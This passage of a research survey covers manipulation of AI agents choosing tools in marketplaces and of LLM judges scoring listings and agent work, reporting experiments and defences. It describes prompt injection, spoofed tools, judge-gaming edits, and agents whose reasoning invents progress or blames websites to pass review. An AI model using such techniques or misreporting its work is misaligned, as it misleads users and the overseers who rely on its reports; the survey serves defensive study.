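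The size of the download term explains the fall. If a listing's similarity to the query is 0.5, a 16% improvement adds about 0.08 to its score, slightly less than a rival gains from its first two downloads. The median listing gets 0.50 from downloads, so the added words alone would be nearly useless against it. They matter most between listings with similar download counts, so a builder who has already faked a few hundred downloads would benefit from them more than a newcomer.

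### Text aimed at the choosing agent

Once a tool is on the shortlist, its builder wants the agent to choose it. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent five suitable tools for each of ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and email validation. A language model then rewrote one tool's name and description over ten rounds. After each round, it received a count of how many of 100 queries had gone to that tool.

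Before the rewriting, each tool received about 20% of the calls. In the best round, the target tool's average share was 81.6% with DeepSeek Chat, 73.6% with GPT-OSS-20B, about 50% with Grok 3 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 45.9% with Qwen 2.5 7B and 34.0% with Llama 3.1 8B. The rewriting was largely unnecessary, because Sneh and colleagues got better results on five of the six models by adding the same untuned boasts to every target tool. With Grok 3 Mini, the boasts raised the share to 89.5%. Names also mattered, as two identical tools had very different selection rates when one name ended in 1 and the other in 2.

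The boasts included false statements about how many people used the tool and who trusted it. An agent that believes such statements is gullible, but its choice isn't irrational. The same applies to one of Saha and colleagues' experiments, in which an agent chose between a skill and a copy with one extra sentence in its description. The sentence exaggerated the skill's abilities, told the agent to use it, or claimed that it was well maintained or secure. The agent chose the copy 77.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, over 2,000 trials with each of GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B.

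In *MPMA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested listing text written in advertising styles. They set up eight kinds of MCP server, each competing with five near-identical rivals, so the manipulated server would win 16.7% of the time by chance. A sentence calling the tool the best in the world won every time in almost all settings. Subtler styles, such as posing as expert advice or appealing to emotion, won on average 91.9% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 78.8% with DeepSeek-V3, 73.8% with Qwen3-235B, 62.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22.2% with GPT-4o. Of these styles, posing as expert advice worked best. The averages cover 320 queries per model, but each combination of style and server has only ten, and many of those results are 0% or 100%.

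Whether empty praise should work is less obvious. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026; a different Wang) separated praise from factual claims. Each trial gave an agent one request and two tools, one of which had phrases like "world-class" or "popular" in its description. A script checked that no phrase contained numbers, units or words about capability. Wang fixed the hypotheses in advance and ran 12,760 trials on GPT-5.4-nano and 3,480 on GPT-5.4-mini, both small models.

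Four kinds of praise together raised the tool's share from 53% to 96% with nano and from 47% to 90% with mini. Wang held back some types of task until the analysis was final, and on those the gain was smaller, at 35 points with nano and 31 with mini. A single superlative did about as well as a true, checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast. These results are provisional because independent raters have not finished checking whether the phrases are empty.

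The position of a tool in the list had an even bigger effect. When the two descriptions were identical, both models favored the first tool, and its share of choices was 72 percentage points higher than the second's. In an earlier exploratory study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the opposite, picking the first tool only 21% of the time.

### When the preferred tool is worse

In many of these experiments the tools were interchangeable and the agent had to pick one, so a small nudge could decide its choice without harming the user. This is unfair to rival builders and matters to a marketplace, but it doesn't show that agents will choose bad tools because of their advertising.

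Wang tested the effect of praising a tool that could not do the job. If the tool covered the wrong region or language, neither model ever chose it, with or without praise. If it had a numerical limit that was too low, praise raised the share of trials in which nano chose it from 16% to 51%, and mini from 0% to 21%. The worst case was file management, where the task involved a 300 MB file and the tools' limits were 5 MB and 2 GB. Nano chose the 5 MB tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. For sending an email to 120 people, where the limits were 3 and 500 recipients, praise raised the error rate only from 0 to 20%. Praise seems to do most harm when the comparison is already difficult, although Wang broke the results down this way after seeing the data, and six types of task are too few to establish the cause.

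In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) assumed an attacker who copies a useful tool, adds harmful behavior, and wants agents to choose the copy. Their program started with the genuine tool's description and rewrote it until a test agent preferred the copy, while keeping the language natural. This took about four and a half minutes per task and required no access to the victim's agent.

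The test agent used Llama-3.3-70B. With ten tools available, it chose the copy over the genuine tool in about 88% of cases on two benchmarks, and with twenty tools in 80%. If it had been unable to tell the two apart, it would have chosen the copy about half the time. Given the same descriptions, four models that were not used in the rewriting chose the copy 82% of the time on average. GPT-5, the only one of the four without public weights, chose it 92% of the time on one benchmark and 90% on the other.

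Dai and colleagues also asked people to rank six descriptions, one genuine and five from different attacks, from most to least suspicious. The description from their own attack had an average rank of 4.00 and the genuine one 4.03, so people found them about equally suspicious. People found attacks that used blunt commands more suspicious, with average ranks below 2.7.

### Tools with a borrowed name

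A simpler attack is to give a tool the same name as a trusted one. The Model Context Protocol requires names to be unique within a server but not between servers, so an agent connected to two servers may see two tools with the same name. It may then send a request meant for one provider to the other. Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) call this mistake provider misbinding in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*.

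The experiment used a genuine server with a tool that fetched and stored datasets, and an attacker's server with one tool. It tested twelve combinations of name, description and schema (the list of inputs a tool accepts) for the attacker's tool. Each of five models made 50 choices per combination. The table shows how often each model called the attacker's tool and, in brackets, the share of trials in which it stopped to ask the user.

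| What the attacker's tool had in common with the genuine one | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% (20%) | 0% (2%) |
| Name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% (46%) | 0% (22%) |
| Name, description and schema | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% (16%) | 6% (94%) |
| Schema and task, plus claims of official approval, under an unrelated name | 50% | 4% | 20% | 42% (56%) | 0% (22%) |

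Copying a tool's name had almost no effect unless the attacker's tool also accepted the right inputs. When everything matched, three models chose the attacker's tool every time, whereas a model with no preference would have chosen it about half the time. Something other than the text could explain this, such as which server's tools came first in the list.

Claude Sonnet 5 usually asked the user which provider to use. This is the safest response, but an unattended agent has no one to ask, and an attacker could exploit it. When the attacker's tool copied the name and description but not the schema, Claude asked in 22% of trials and otherwise called the genuine tool. When the attacker supplied ten such tools, Claude asked every time. The attacker's tools got no calls, but they kept the genuine tool from being called without the user's help.

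### Sellers who answer first

In the studies described so far, each agent made a single choice from a list. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

In one experiment, some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, including invented awards, fake customer reviews, warnings about rivals and commands disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though Gemini was partly vulnerable to the strongest disguised commands. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and disguised commands often led them to send all their payments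 to the manipulative business.

The order of search results also made little difference to the strong models, unlike in Wang's two-tool tests. In the market, an agent could question the businesses it found, so it had more information than a description.

Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. When three identical businesses competed, the first to make an offer won 60% to 100% of the time, and the third rarely won. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage at 10 to 30 times, but it was not always that large. When choosing contractors, GPT-4.1 picked the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best at resisting manipulative text but among the most biased towards the first offer, which it took every time in some conditions.

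A seller in such a market gains more from answering quickly than from improving its service or its description. The marketplace could remove this advantage by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them together in random order. Showing agents more search results would not necessarily help. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, the benefit customers got fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. This was partly because the agents contacted few of the extra businesses and often contacted the wrong ones.

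### Whether newer models are harder to sway

Most of these studies tested small or older models, and none tested the leading models of late 2026. Their results on the newer models they included are mixed.

Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that crude manipulation is losing its power over the stronger models. In *AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (November 2026) reported on nine models that went Christmas shopping 6,156 times. The models often bought the fake deal, but Claude Opus never did.

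Subtler attacks have remained more effective. GPT-5 chose Dai and colleagues' copies about nine times in ten, and GPT-5.4 chose the tool with the borrowed name, description and inputs every time. In Wang's exploratory study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the sales-heavy description over a neutral one 68% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3 did so 95% of the time. No single kind of praise had much effect on Claude.

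Models differ between companies at least as much as between generations. GPT-4o was the hardest to influence in the advertising experiment and one of the easiest in the simulated market. As models improve, they should get better at comparing file sizes and discounting invented awards. They have less room to improve when two descriptions are nearly the same, because nothing in the text then shows which tool is genuine.

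Competition may also limit what advertising can achieve. When six of eight time servers used manipulative descriptions, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a plain one every time, and the models' replies gave its simplicity as the reason. GPT-4o and Qwen3 still chose manipulative ones. The test covered only one kind of server, so it is weak evidence that manipulative descriptions would stop working in a market where most sellers used them.

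### Defences that change or filter the text

A model could rewrite every description in neutral language before the agent sees it. Sneh and colleagues tested this on all six of their models. The table shows the average share of calls that went to the manipulated tool, where a fair share would be 20%.

| Attack | No defence | Descriptions paraphrased | Paraphrased, and attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
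| Fixed boasts | 65% | 27% | not reported |
| ToolTweak | 56% | 39% | 49% |

Paraphrasing tool descriptions removes most of the effect of ordinary boasting, which is probably the most common kind of manipulation. It does much less against ToolTweak, and an attacker who practises against the defence recovers more than half of the lost effect. The paraphraser changed only the descriptions, so any advantage from the tool's name remained. It also can't detect false claims about a tool's abilities, and would presumably restate them in plainer words.

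A perplexity filter tries to block suspicious text before it enters the catalogue by measuring how surprising the text is to a language model. Random-looking strings score high, so the filter might catch the ones that Saha and colleagues added to raise search scores, though 20 tokens in a long file could be hard to notice. The filter failed on ToolTweak's descriptions, which had lower average perplexity than the originals. The two ranges overlapped almost completely, so any threshold would also have flagged normal descriptions. The manipulated descriptions were much longer, and length and perplexity together separated the two groups fairly well. Sneh and colleagues did not turn this into a working detector, and an attacker could respond by writing shorter descriptions.

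Dai and colleagues' program already treats low perplexity as one of its goals. They ran its descriptions through four existing detectors for MCP tools and a fifth based on a language model. None flagged more than 4.25%. Three of the detectors caught every example of an older attack that put its commands inside a conspicuous tag, and the language model caught 85% of one that used blunt commands. The four detectors for MCP tools missed nearly all of the latter. They look mainly for orders and dangerous instructions, whereas a well-written copy just describes a tool. (Attempts to influence a reviewing model directly belong to the next section.)

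In Wang's exploratory study, warning agents that some tools were commercial partners affected only Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose the promoted tool 12 points less often. A "Sponsored" label next to the tool worked better, lowering its share of choices by 26 to 34 points for four of the five models, but it barely affected DeepSeek-V3. The label also would not apply to builders who praise their own tools without paying for placement.

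### Fixed fields and hidden praise

A registry can also require builders to state what a tool does in fixed fields, such as maximum file size, instead of free prose. Wang compared the two formats in cases where one tool's numerical limit was too low for the task. The table shows how often GPT-5.4-nano chose the tool that could do the job.

| | Prose | Fixed fields |
|---|---|---|
| No praise | 84% | 88% |
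| Praise on the weaker tool | 49% | 75% |

The fields helped mainly by weakening the effect of praise. Without praise, nano could compare limits nearly as well in prose as in fields. For GPT-5.4-mini, the fields made no difference as long as the praise stayed, and removing the praise added 13 points. Hiding promotional text from the agent therefore looks more reliable than adding fields, and the registry can still show that text to people. With both measures, nano chose correctly 88% of the time and mini always did.

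These tests involved only two tools at a time and two small models, and they assumed that the fields were true. A builder who can no longer call his tool "world-class" could enter a false file limit instead. The registry would have to check that limit, which it could do by uploading a file, but it has no way to check "world-class".

Wang's third recommendation is to randomise the order of listings. An agent may still favour a position, but randomising spreads the benefit evenly, so no builder can profit from it. A registry that also wants to put better tools first would have to randomise at least the order of tools it considers equally good.

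### Binding a tool to its provider

None of these measures stops a tool that describes its task accurately but uses someone else's name. Rewriting its description in neutral words would make it look even more like the original. Anbiaee and colleagues propose giving each tool an identity tied to a verified provider, for example through a digitally signed list of the provider's tools, and having the agent's software check that identity before every call. Software package registries already take similar measures, because attackers also publish packages with familiar names there.

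Anbiaee and colleagues did not test the proposed signature check. In principle, it should prevent their attack completely if the software enforces it, because the attacker can copy a provider's name but not its signature. It would not stop a provider from exaggerating under its real identity, or help a user who wants a dataset fetched and has never heard of either provider.

The check also can't be left to the model. In half of Anbiaee and colleagues' requests, the user stressed the intended provider or the trusted destination. When the name, description and schema all matched, GPT-5.4 still called the attacker's tool every time.

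## Persuading the LLM judge

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares listings, answers or records of work. A marketplace can show the judge's verdict to everyone, so a builder who learns how to get favorable verdicts gains with every later visitor. When a builder's wording misleads an agent, the result is a bad choice for one user.

### Where judges already score listings

*Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,497 software-engineering skills from four marketplaces in June 2026 and examined the ratings that three of the four publish. Alongside its malware scanners, ClawHub uses an LLM judge to rate each skill OK, Note or Concern on five checks: whether its abilities match its stated purpose, whether its instructions stay within that purpose, whether it is risky to install, whether it asks for more passwords and keys than it needs, and whether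 it seeks excessive lasting access to the machine. The judge rated 68% of the skills OK on installation, but only 33% on passwords and keys and 23% on the scope of their instructions. These ratings don't enter the search score described earlier, so a builder would want to influence them mainly to make a skill look safe.

SkillHub, a more general registry, displays scores for security, practicality, output quality, instruction clarity, maintainability and innovation. Cao and colleagues don't say whether a model or a person assigns them. Most scores are near the top of the scale. Even on innovation, the lowest-scoring category, only 6% of skills scored 5 or below. A third marketplace, SkillNet, grades skills Good, Average or Poor, and at most 0.5% were graded Poor on any quality for which Cao and colleagues give figures.

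Scores from models bunch together in the same way. *SkillCenter* (2026) describes a skill library in which GPT-5.2 gives each new skill a whole number from 1 to 5. The library is set to exclude anything below 3, which removes about 3% of skills. Most of the rest get a 4, and the averages for most technical fields lie between roughly 4.0 and 4.2. The score can filter out broken skills but is little help in choosing between two working ones. If a marketplace ranked skills by this score, a builder who raised a skill's score by one point would move it past most of the catalogue.

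*SkillCorpus* (2026) does use a judged score for ranking. It calculates

$$\text{score} = 0.85\,q + 0.15\,r + b,$$

where $q$ is the quality of the skill's content, $r$ is a starting value for the source the skill came from, and $b$ is a small bonus. The score runs from 0 to 1, and certain serious faults set it to zero. A skill that includes a folder of scripts gets a bonus of 0.05, which is worth as much as an extra 0.059 of judged quality. A builder could collect that bonus without persuading the judge of anything.

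There are also plans to have judges rate whole agents. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)* describes a project with the Consumer Reports Innovation Lab. The partners intend to build a judge with its own tools that looks for risky behaviour in agents' interactions, and to test it first in simulated settings. They also want an open, neutral service that rates how well agents perform and which legal duties of care and loyalty they meet. The project page gives no results.

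### What the judge reads, and who wrote it

An LLM judge takes a block of text written by several parties and returns a verdict. It can score one item alone (pointwise judging) or choose between two (pairwise judging).

| What the judge reads | Who writes it | What a builder can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric (the scoring instructions) | Marketplace | Little, unless outsiders can propose changes |
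| Listing text or an agent's answer | Builder or agent | Polish the style or insert text aimed at the judge |
| The agent's stated reasoning and final report | Agent, following the builder's instructions | Exaggerate success |
| Log of actions and their results | Whoever runs the agent | Alter it, if the agent runs on the builder's servers |

When a judge rates a skill from its files, the skill's builder has written everything the judge reads except the rubric. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) gives a typical rubric, in which the judge decides whether the description makes the skill's purpose clear in one reading, whether the examples cover the requests an agent will get, whether a realistic request would lead to this skill, and whether the instructions say what to do when something fails. Honest builders improve their skills by attending to these questions, but a good writer could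 score well on all of them with a skill that doesn't work.

### Style

LLM judges have known preferences unrelated to quality. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) lists position bias (favouring the answer in a particular slot), verbosity bias (favouring the longer answer) and self-enhancement bias (favouring answers from the judge's own model family). For agents there is also a possible bias towards longer records of work. KC measured some of these biases by taking a good answer, damaging a copy, and having a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, pick the better one. Swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict on 37% of the English pairs. When the damaged copy was longer because it repeated itself, the judge chose it 7.5% of the time in English and 25% in Hindi. The test used only ten original answers per language and one small judge, so the numbers are only indicative.

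*Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) presents BITE, a program that learns which style edits raise a particular judge's scores, using only the scores themselves. It starts with one answer and chooses from eight kinds of edit, such as changing the length or tone, that are meant to preserve the meaning. In each round, BITE takes an answer from a small pool of the best so far, picks an edit, has a language model apply it, and submits the result to the judge. It uses the change in score to measure how well the edit worked, and adds the new answer to the pool if it scores high enough.

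Choosing the edit is what mathematicians call a contextual bandit problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines and must split his money between the one that has paid best and those he has barely tried. BITE picks the edit $b$ with the highest value of

$$x^\top\hat\theta_b + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_b^{-1}x}.$$

Here $x$ is a list of numbers representing the question and the current answer. The first term is the edit's expected gain, estimated from earlier rounds. The second is larger when BITE has seldom tried the edit on similar answers, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Suppose that $\alpha = 1$, and that lengthening an answer has an estimated gain of 0.3 points with an uncertainty of 0.1, while changing its tone has an estimated gain of 0.1 points with an uncertainty of 0.4. The totals are 0.4 and 0.5, so BITE tries changing the tone. If the gain is smaller than estimated, both terms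 for tone shrink and BITE goes back to lengthening the answer.

Yang and colleagues let BITE submit 25 versions of each answer to five judges, all 2025-era models. It raised the score in more than 65% of cases, by an average of 1.3 to 2.0 points on a nine-point scale. The starting answers were already good, and another model rated most of the edited versions more than 90% similar in meaning to the originals.

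They also tested BITE on automated reviews of research papers and compared it with two simpler methods. One asked a model to improve the writing in every round, and the other chose from BITE's eight edits at random.

| Judge | Starting score | Repeated rewriting | Random edits | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 6.84 | 7.31 | 7.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 6.59 | 7.18 | 7.44 |
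| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.90 | 8.17 | 8.34 | 8.38 |
| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.53 | 7.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.01 | 6.37 | 6.43 | 6.50 |

On four of the five judges, random edits produced more than 80% of BITE's gain. Most of the gain therefore came from trying many versions and keeping the best, which takes no special skill. Some of it may be luck, because a judge doesn't always give the same text the same score, and the highest of 25 scores tends to be a lucky one.

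This suggests that a marketplace should worry less about clever edits than about how often builders can see their scores. It could score each listing once a month, or show only a broad grade. Neither measure would work if builders could run the same judge themselves, and SkillCenter names the model it uses. Keeping the rubric secret wouldn't prevent BITE either, since BITE works without access to it.

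Style correction, the usual remedy, estimates how many points an answer gains from simple features such as length and headings, then subtracts them. It barely changed BITE's scores, apparently because BITE's edits worked through subtler features. All five judges gave higher scores to longer text and italics, but they differed on other features. For example, Gemini and Qwen rewarded special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek penalised them. Answers tuned for one judge mostly failed to raise scores with another, so a marketplace might make the method less effective by switching unpredictably between judges. It would then have to rescore the whole catalogue at every switch to keep scores comparable, because, as *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* points out, absolute scores depend on the judge model.

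### Inserted instructions and score-raising phrases

A builder can also add text aimed at the judge, either an instruction to give a high score or a phrase that happens to raise the score. Most of the early results date from 2024. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes how Raina and colleagues searched for short phrases that raised scores on a small open model. Adding these phrases, some as short as four words, to any text then made larger models such as GPT-3.5 give it top marks regardless of quality. Pairwise judges were harder to fool because the same phrase has to make the judge pick answer A when the text is in slot A and answer B when it is in slot B, and these aims conflict.

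In the same year, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, by Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues, showed that a "null model", which gives the same reply to every question, could get high win rates on automatic benchmarks. Yang and colleagues compared BITE with the null model, which gained between 0.4 and 1.1 points on their nine-point scale. BITE did better with every judge, though it had 25 tries and the null model had only one.

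Al Masoud and colleagues also report that, in one 2025 study of judges used in training, a single punctuation mark or the opening words of an explanation could get a wrong answer accepted up to 80% of the time. A filter that looks for commands would let such text through because it contains none.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. To separate persuasion from real improvement, they started with deliberately poor answers and subtracted any change in measured quality from the change in score. On translations, the strongest attack, which combined several kinds of inserted text, raised scores more than the content justified 94.55% of the time. In pairwise judging, the judges failed to pick the good answer in 51.06% of comparisons, about the rate expected from random guessing. Some of those failures could be ordinary error, because the figure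 includes wrong choices the judge would have made without the attack.

Across three attacks and four judges, the judges failed to prefer the good answer in an average of 74.0% of comparisons of code summaries and 69.6% of text summaries, but in only 28% to 31% of those on logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Rating how clear or practical a skill is resembles judging a summary more than checking a mathematics answer.

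Commercial judges are harder to fool. Li and colleagues found that the standard attacks had little effect on a judging service sold by Alibaba Cloud, but adding irrelevant text to the end of one flawed answer made its overall score vary between about 4 and 8 out of 10, depending on the length of the addition. They tried this on a single answer, so it shows only that the service can fail in this way.

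In Li and colleagues' tests, attacks raised GPT-5's scores in 82.82% of cases, but the average rise was only about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, tested 15 strategies for hiding text aimed at the reviewing model in research papers. They tried them on 13 models, and none of the strategies made GPT-5 accept more papers. The two results are consistent, because a rise of about 1.2 points rarely gets a bad paper accepted. The same rise could easily lift a listing several places in a ranking where most scores are nearly equal. A marketplace that uses a judge to keep out bad listings is therefore safer from inserted text than one that sorts by the judge's score.

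The other models Sahoo and colleagues tested varied widely in their resistance. The acceptance rate of Mistral Small, an open model, rose by up to 86 percentage points on a set of papers that included blank conference templates. Qwen3 mostly resisted. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose by up to 13 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted at most one more paper out of 50. Invented endorsements often backfired. False claims that a workshop had unanimously approved the paper lowered the average score GPT-5 gave by about one point out of 35, whereas false claims of popularity helped sellers in the tool-choice experiments. A model reviewing a paper may read such claims more sceptically than one choosing a tool, but the experiments differ in too many ways to confirm that.

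### The agent's account of its own work

Marketplaces can also judge an agent by what it does. The judge then reads a record of what the agent saw, the steps it took and, usually, its written reasoning. That reasoning is made up of the agent's own claims, and the builder can influence them through the agent's instructions without knowing anything about the judge.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026), by researchers at the University of Michigan, LG AI Research and the University of Illinois, began with a small experiment on two browser agents. Both ran on GPT-5 mini and attempted the same kinds of booking, shopping and navigation tasks, 50 in all. The researchers told one agent to describe any problems plainly, and the other to sound confident and treat problems as minor. The agents succeeded about equally often, but the LLM judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate, GLM-4.1V by 19.6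 percentage points and GPT-4o by 22.9.

Instructions about tone might also change what an agent does, so in the main experiment the researchers collected 800 records of agents working on 659 web tasks and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite only the reasoning, one step at a time. The clicks, typed text and screenshots stayed the same, so any change in the verdict had to come from the rewritten reasoning. Nine models then judged whether each task had succeeded. The correct answers came from existing benchmarks or from GPT-5, whose labels the researchers checked against human judgments.

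They tried five ways of rewriting the agent's reasoning. Two changed only the tone, making the agent sound either competent or careful. The other three added false content by inventing progress, blaming the website for imaginary faults, or quietly redefining the task so that the agent's work seemed to satisfy it. In one example, a user wanted a hotel from 30 March and the agent clicked on 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly called this a failure. When the rewritten reasoning said that the agent had selected 30 March and the site had confirmed it, the same judge called the task a success, even though the record still showed the wrong date.

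Invented progress worked best. With GPT-4o as the judge, it raised the false positive rate (the share of failed tasks that the judge passed) by 27.3 points, from about 29% to about 56%. That is a relative increase of 93.8%, and the paper's headline figure of "up to 90%" is also a relative increase. The stronger judges made this mistake less often. Blaming the website raised Claude Sonnet 4's false positive rate by 7.8 points and o4-mini's by 7.5, which more than doubled o4-mini's rate because it started so low. A confident tone alone typically added 5 to 10 points, and a careful tone had the smallest effect.

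The researchers suspected that the judges were bad at reading screenshots, so they replaced the images with written captions. The rise for GPT-4o was still 17.5 points. Judges with similar accuracy on the unaltered records also differed widely in how easily the rewriting fooled them, so a marketplace that chose its judge by a standard accuracy test could pick one of the most easily fooled.

Among the individual mistakes, the researchers found judges that accepted a statement the log contradicted, or gave credit for systematic effort on an unfinished task. Some judges also accepted excuses. For instance, an agent that only sent a contact form instead of completing its task could pass if it blamed the site in its reasoning.

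All nine judges are models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The experiment also doesn't measure how often agents produce false reasoning, though there is a little evidence on this from another study. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten cases in which agents in a working system claimed to have fixed a piece of code, and four of the claims failed. Ten claims are too few to give a rate, and a false claim can be an honest mistake, but a judge that believed the agents would have passed all ten.

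### Warnings, filters and panels

The easiest defence is to warn the judge. *Gaming the Judge* added instructions to rely on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's reasoning. When that reasoning described invented progress, the warning cut the rise in GPT-4o's false positive rate from 27 points to 18. For o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, the rise fell from 7.5 points to 3. The rise was largest for Pixtral, a small open model, and the warning reduced it the least, from 36 points to 32.

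A rubric listing the specific tasks the agent had to complete also helped some judges, but less consistently, and several judges still showed rises of ten points or more under both measures. Warnings had no measurable effect on inserted instructions. Li and colleagues compared eight defences on translations, and the table lists five of them below the results with no defence. For filters, the last column gives the share of honest answers accepted; for defences that don't block anything, it shows how closely honest answers kept their normal scores.

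| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Honest work preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 100% |
| Warning in the judge's instructions | 62% | 93% |
| Repeating the judge's task after the text | 64% | 92% |
| Filter for improbable wording | 28% | 43% |
| A second model that looks for manipulation | 27% | 67% |
| Splitting words into unusual pieces | 17% | 30% |

Every measure that stopped many attacks also badly damaged honest work. The second model was the best compromise, but it still rejected a third of honest answers. The results varied greatly between languages. None of the attackers adapted to the defence, so a real attacker might do better than the figures in the middle column.

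Small changes in the rubric can matter as much as a separate defence. One inserted-text attack on the judge Mistral-7B succeeded 37.5% of the time with one widely used rubric and 96.25% with another. Li and colleagues searched for better wording, one component at a time, and lowered the success rate to 14.17%. They tuned the wording against the same attack on a different judge, and it also mostly held up against two other attacks. The improved rubric tells the judge to produce its own answer before looking at the candidates, but so does the rubric with the 96.25% rate, so this instruction can't fully explain the improvement.

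This sensitivity also makes the rubric a target. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Ding and colleagues in which small edits to a rubric reduced a judge's accuracy on harmlessness by up to 27.9% in the area the attacker targeted, without reducing its accuracy on standard tests. Independent evaluators rated the altered rubrics better written than the originals. A marketplace that accepts rubric suggestions from builders should therefore test every change on the categories those builders sell in.

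Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking a majority vote helps a little. Going from 4 votes to 32 reduced the effect of a confident tone on GPT-4o by about a third, but invented progress remained effective. Because all the votes come from one model, adding more reduces random error but not the errors the votes share.

A panel of different models does better. Al Masoud and colleagues report a study in which attackers got past individual defences 32% to 67% of the time, while a committee of seven models with different designs reduced the success rate to between 10% and 19%. If a text fools each of seven judges independently 30% of the time, it fools a majority about 13% of the time. If it fools each of them 60% of the time, it fools a majority about 71% of the time, which is worse than using one judge. A panel therefore only helps if its members are reasonably hard to fool and the same text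 doesn't fool them all. Evidence on the second condition is mixed, since BITE transferred poorly from one judge to another, but the phrases that Raina and colleagues found worked on several models.

The judge could also compare listings side by side. In Li and colleagues' tests with one small judge, the attacked answer came first less often when the judge chose among three candidates than between two. But a marketplace with 65,000 listings can't compare them all, so it would have to work from samples.

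### Good work that fails

One defense is to hide the agent's reasoning from the judge. *Gaming the Judge* tested this on unaltered records, and the judges missed more real successes, by as much as 13 points for o4-mini. An honest explanation helps a judge understand why an agent clicked on something.

Hiding the reasoning or warning the judge made it up to 30% to 40% less likely to change a correct verdict of failure after the rewriting, but the judges also recognised 10 to 20 fewer of every 100 successful tasks. This loss also appeared with the stronger warnings. The researchers concluded that these measures mostly make the judge stricter and do not help it tell real progress from invented progress.

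Whether that trade is good depends on how much of the work is bad. Suppose a marketplace judges 1,000 jobs, 800 of them done properly, and every agent gives a flattering account of its work. A warning that cuts the rise in false positives by 9 points, as it did for GPT-4o, would stop 18 of the 200 bad jobs from passing. If the judge also recognised 15 fewer of every 100 good jobs, 120 good jobs would newly fail. The two numbers would be equal only if about five in eight jobs were bad. This calculation is rough because the 9 points and the 15 come from different parts of the study, and letting through a harmful agent may be much worse than failing a good one. But in a marketplace where most agents are competent, a strict judge would probably do more damage than the flattery did.

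Making the judge stricter also doesn't make the ranking fair. If two agents have the same true success rate, GPT-4o would still rate the one instructed to sound confident higher after the warning, though by a smaller margin. This gives an honest builder whose agent reports its problems plainly a reason to change the agent's instructions.

### Checking claims against the record

*Gaming the Judge* recommends judges that verify each claim against evidence. Ordinary software does this most reliably. If an agent claims to have fixed a bug, a program can look for the change in the code, which is how the ten claims above were rechecked. But much of an agent's work can't be tested by a program.

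When claims are less precise, checkers can disagree about what counts as support. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a mechanical check, which tested answers against the log of tool calls, with an LLM judge that read the question, the whole log and the answer. Over 1,917 records, the mechanical check accepted 20.9% of answers as supported and the judge accepted 6.4%. They agreed 77.6% of the time, but two unrelated checks with the same acceptance rates would have agreed about 75% of the time, because both rejected most answers. The paper treats passing the mechanical check as necessary but not sufficient for the judge's approval, which doesn't fit the totals well, since they imply that the mechanical check rejected more than half of the answers the judge accepted. At least one of the two was often wrong, so a builder whose listing failed either check would have grounds to complain.

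A judge can also check the results of an agent's work directly. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recreates files, databases and office documents as an agent left them and gives the judge tools to inspect them. For research tasks, the judge can search the web. Over 516 records from 155 tasks, judges with tools scored 0.13 higher on F1 than judges that only read the record, but they still averaged only 0.72. The two models given tools, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, are about a year old, and the records came from agents that weren't trying to deceive anyone, so a current judge facing a dishonest builder could score higher or lower.

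Letting the judge inspect the work protects against false accounts better than any warning can, because a judge that opens the file doesn't have to rely on the agent's description of it. But the marketplace has to control the place where the work happened. If the agent runs on the builder's own servers, the builder supplies both the log and the account of the work. The marketplace also has to be able to recreate the result. Shi and colleagues left out tasks such as shopping and travel, which would have included the hotel booking for 30 March, because prices, ratings and links change too quickly.

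## Behaving well only when tested

A judge learns more from an agent's finished file than from the agent's account of it, but both show only what happened during the test. A listing can do better in tests than in use because its builder entered many versions and published the one with the luckiest score, the agent found a way to score without doing the task, or the listing behaves differently during review.

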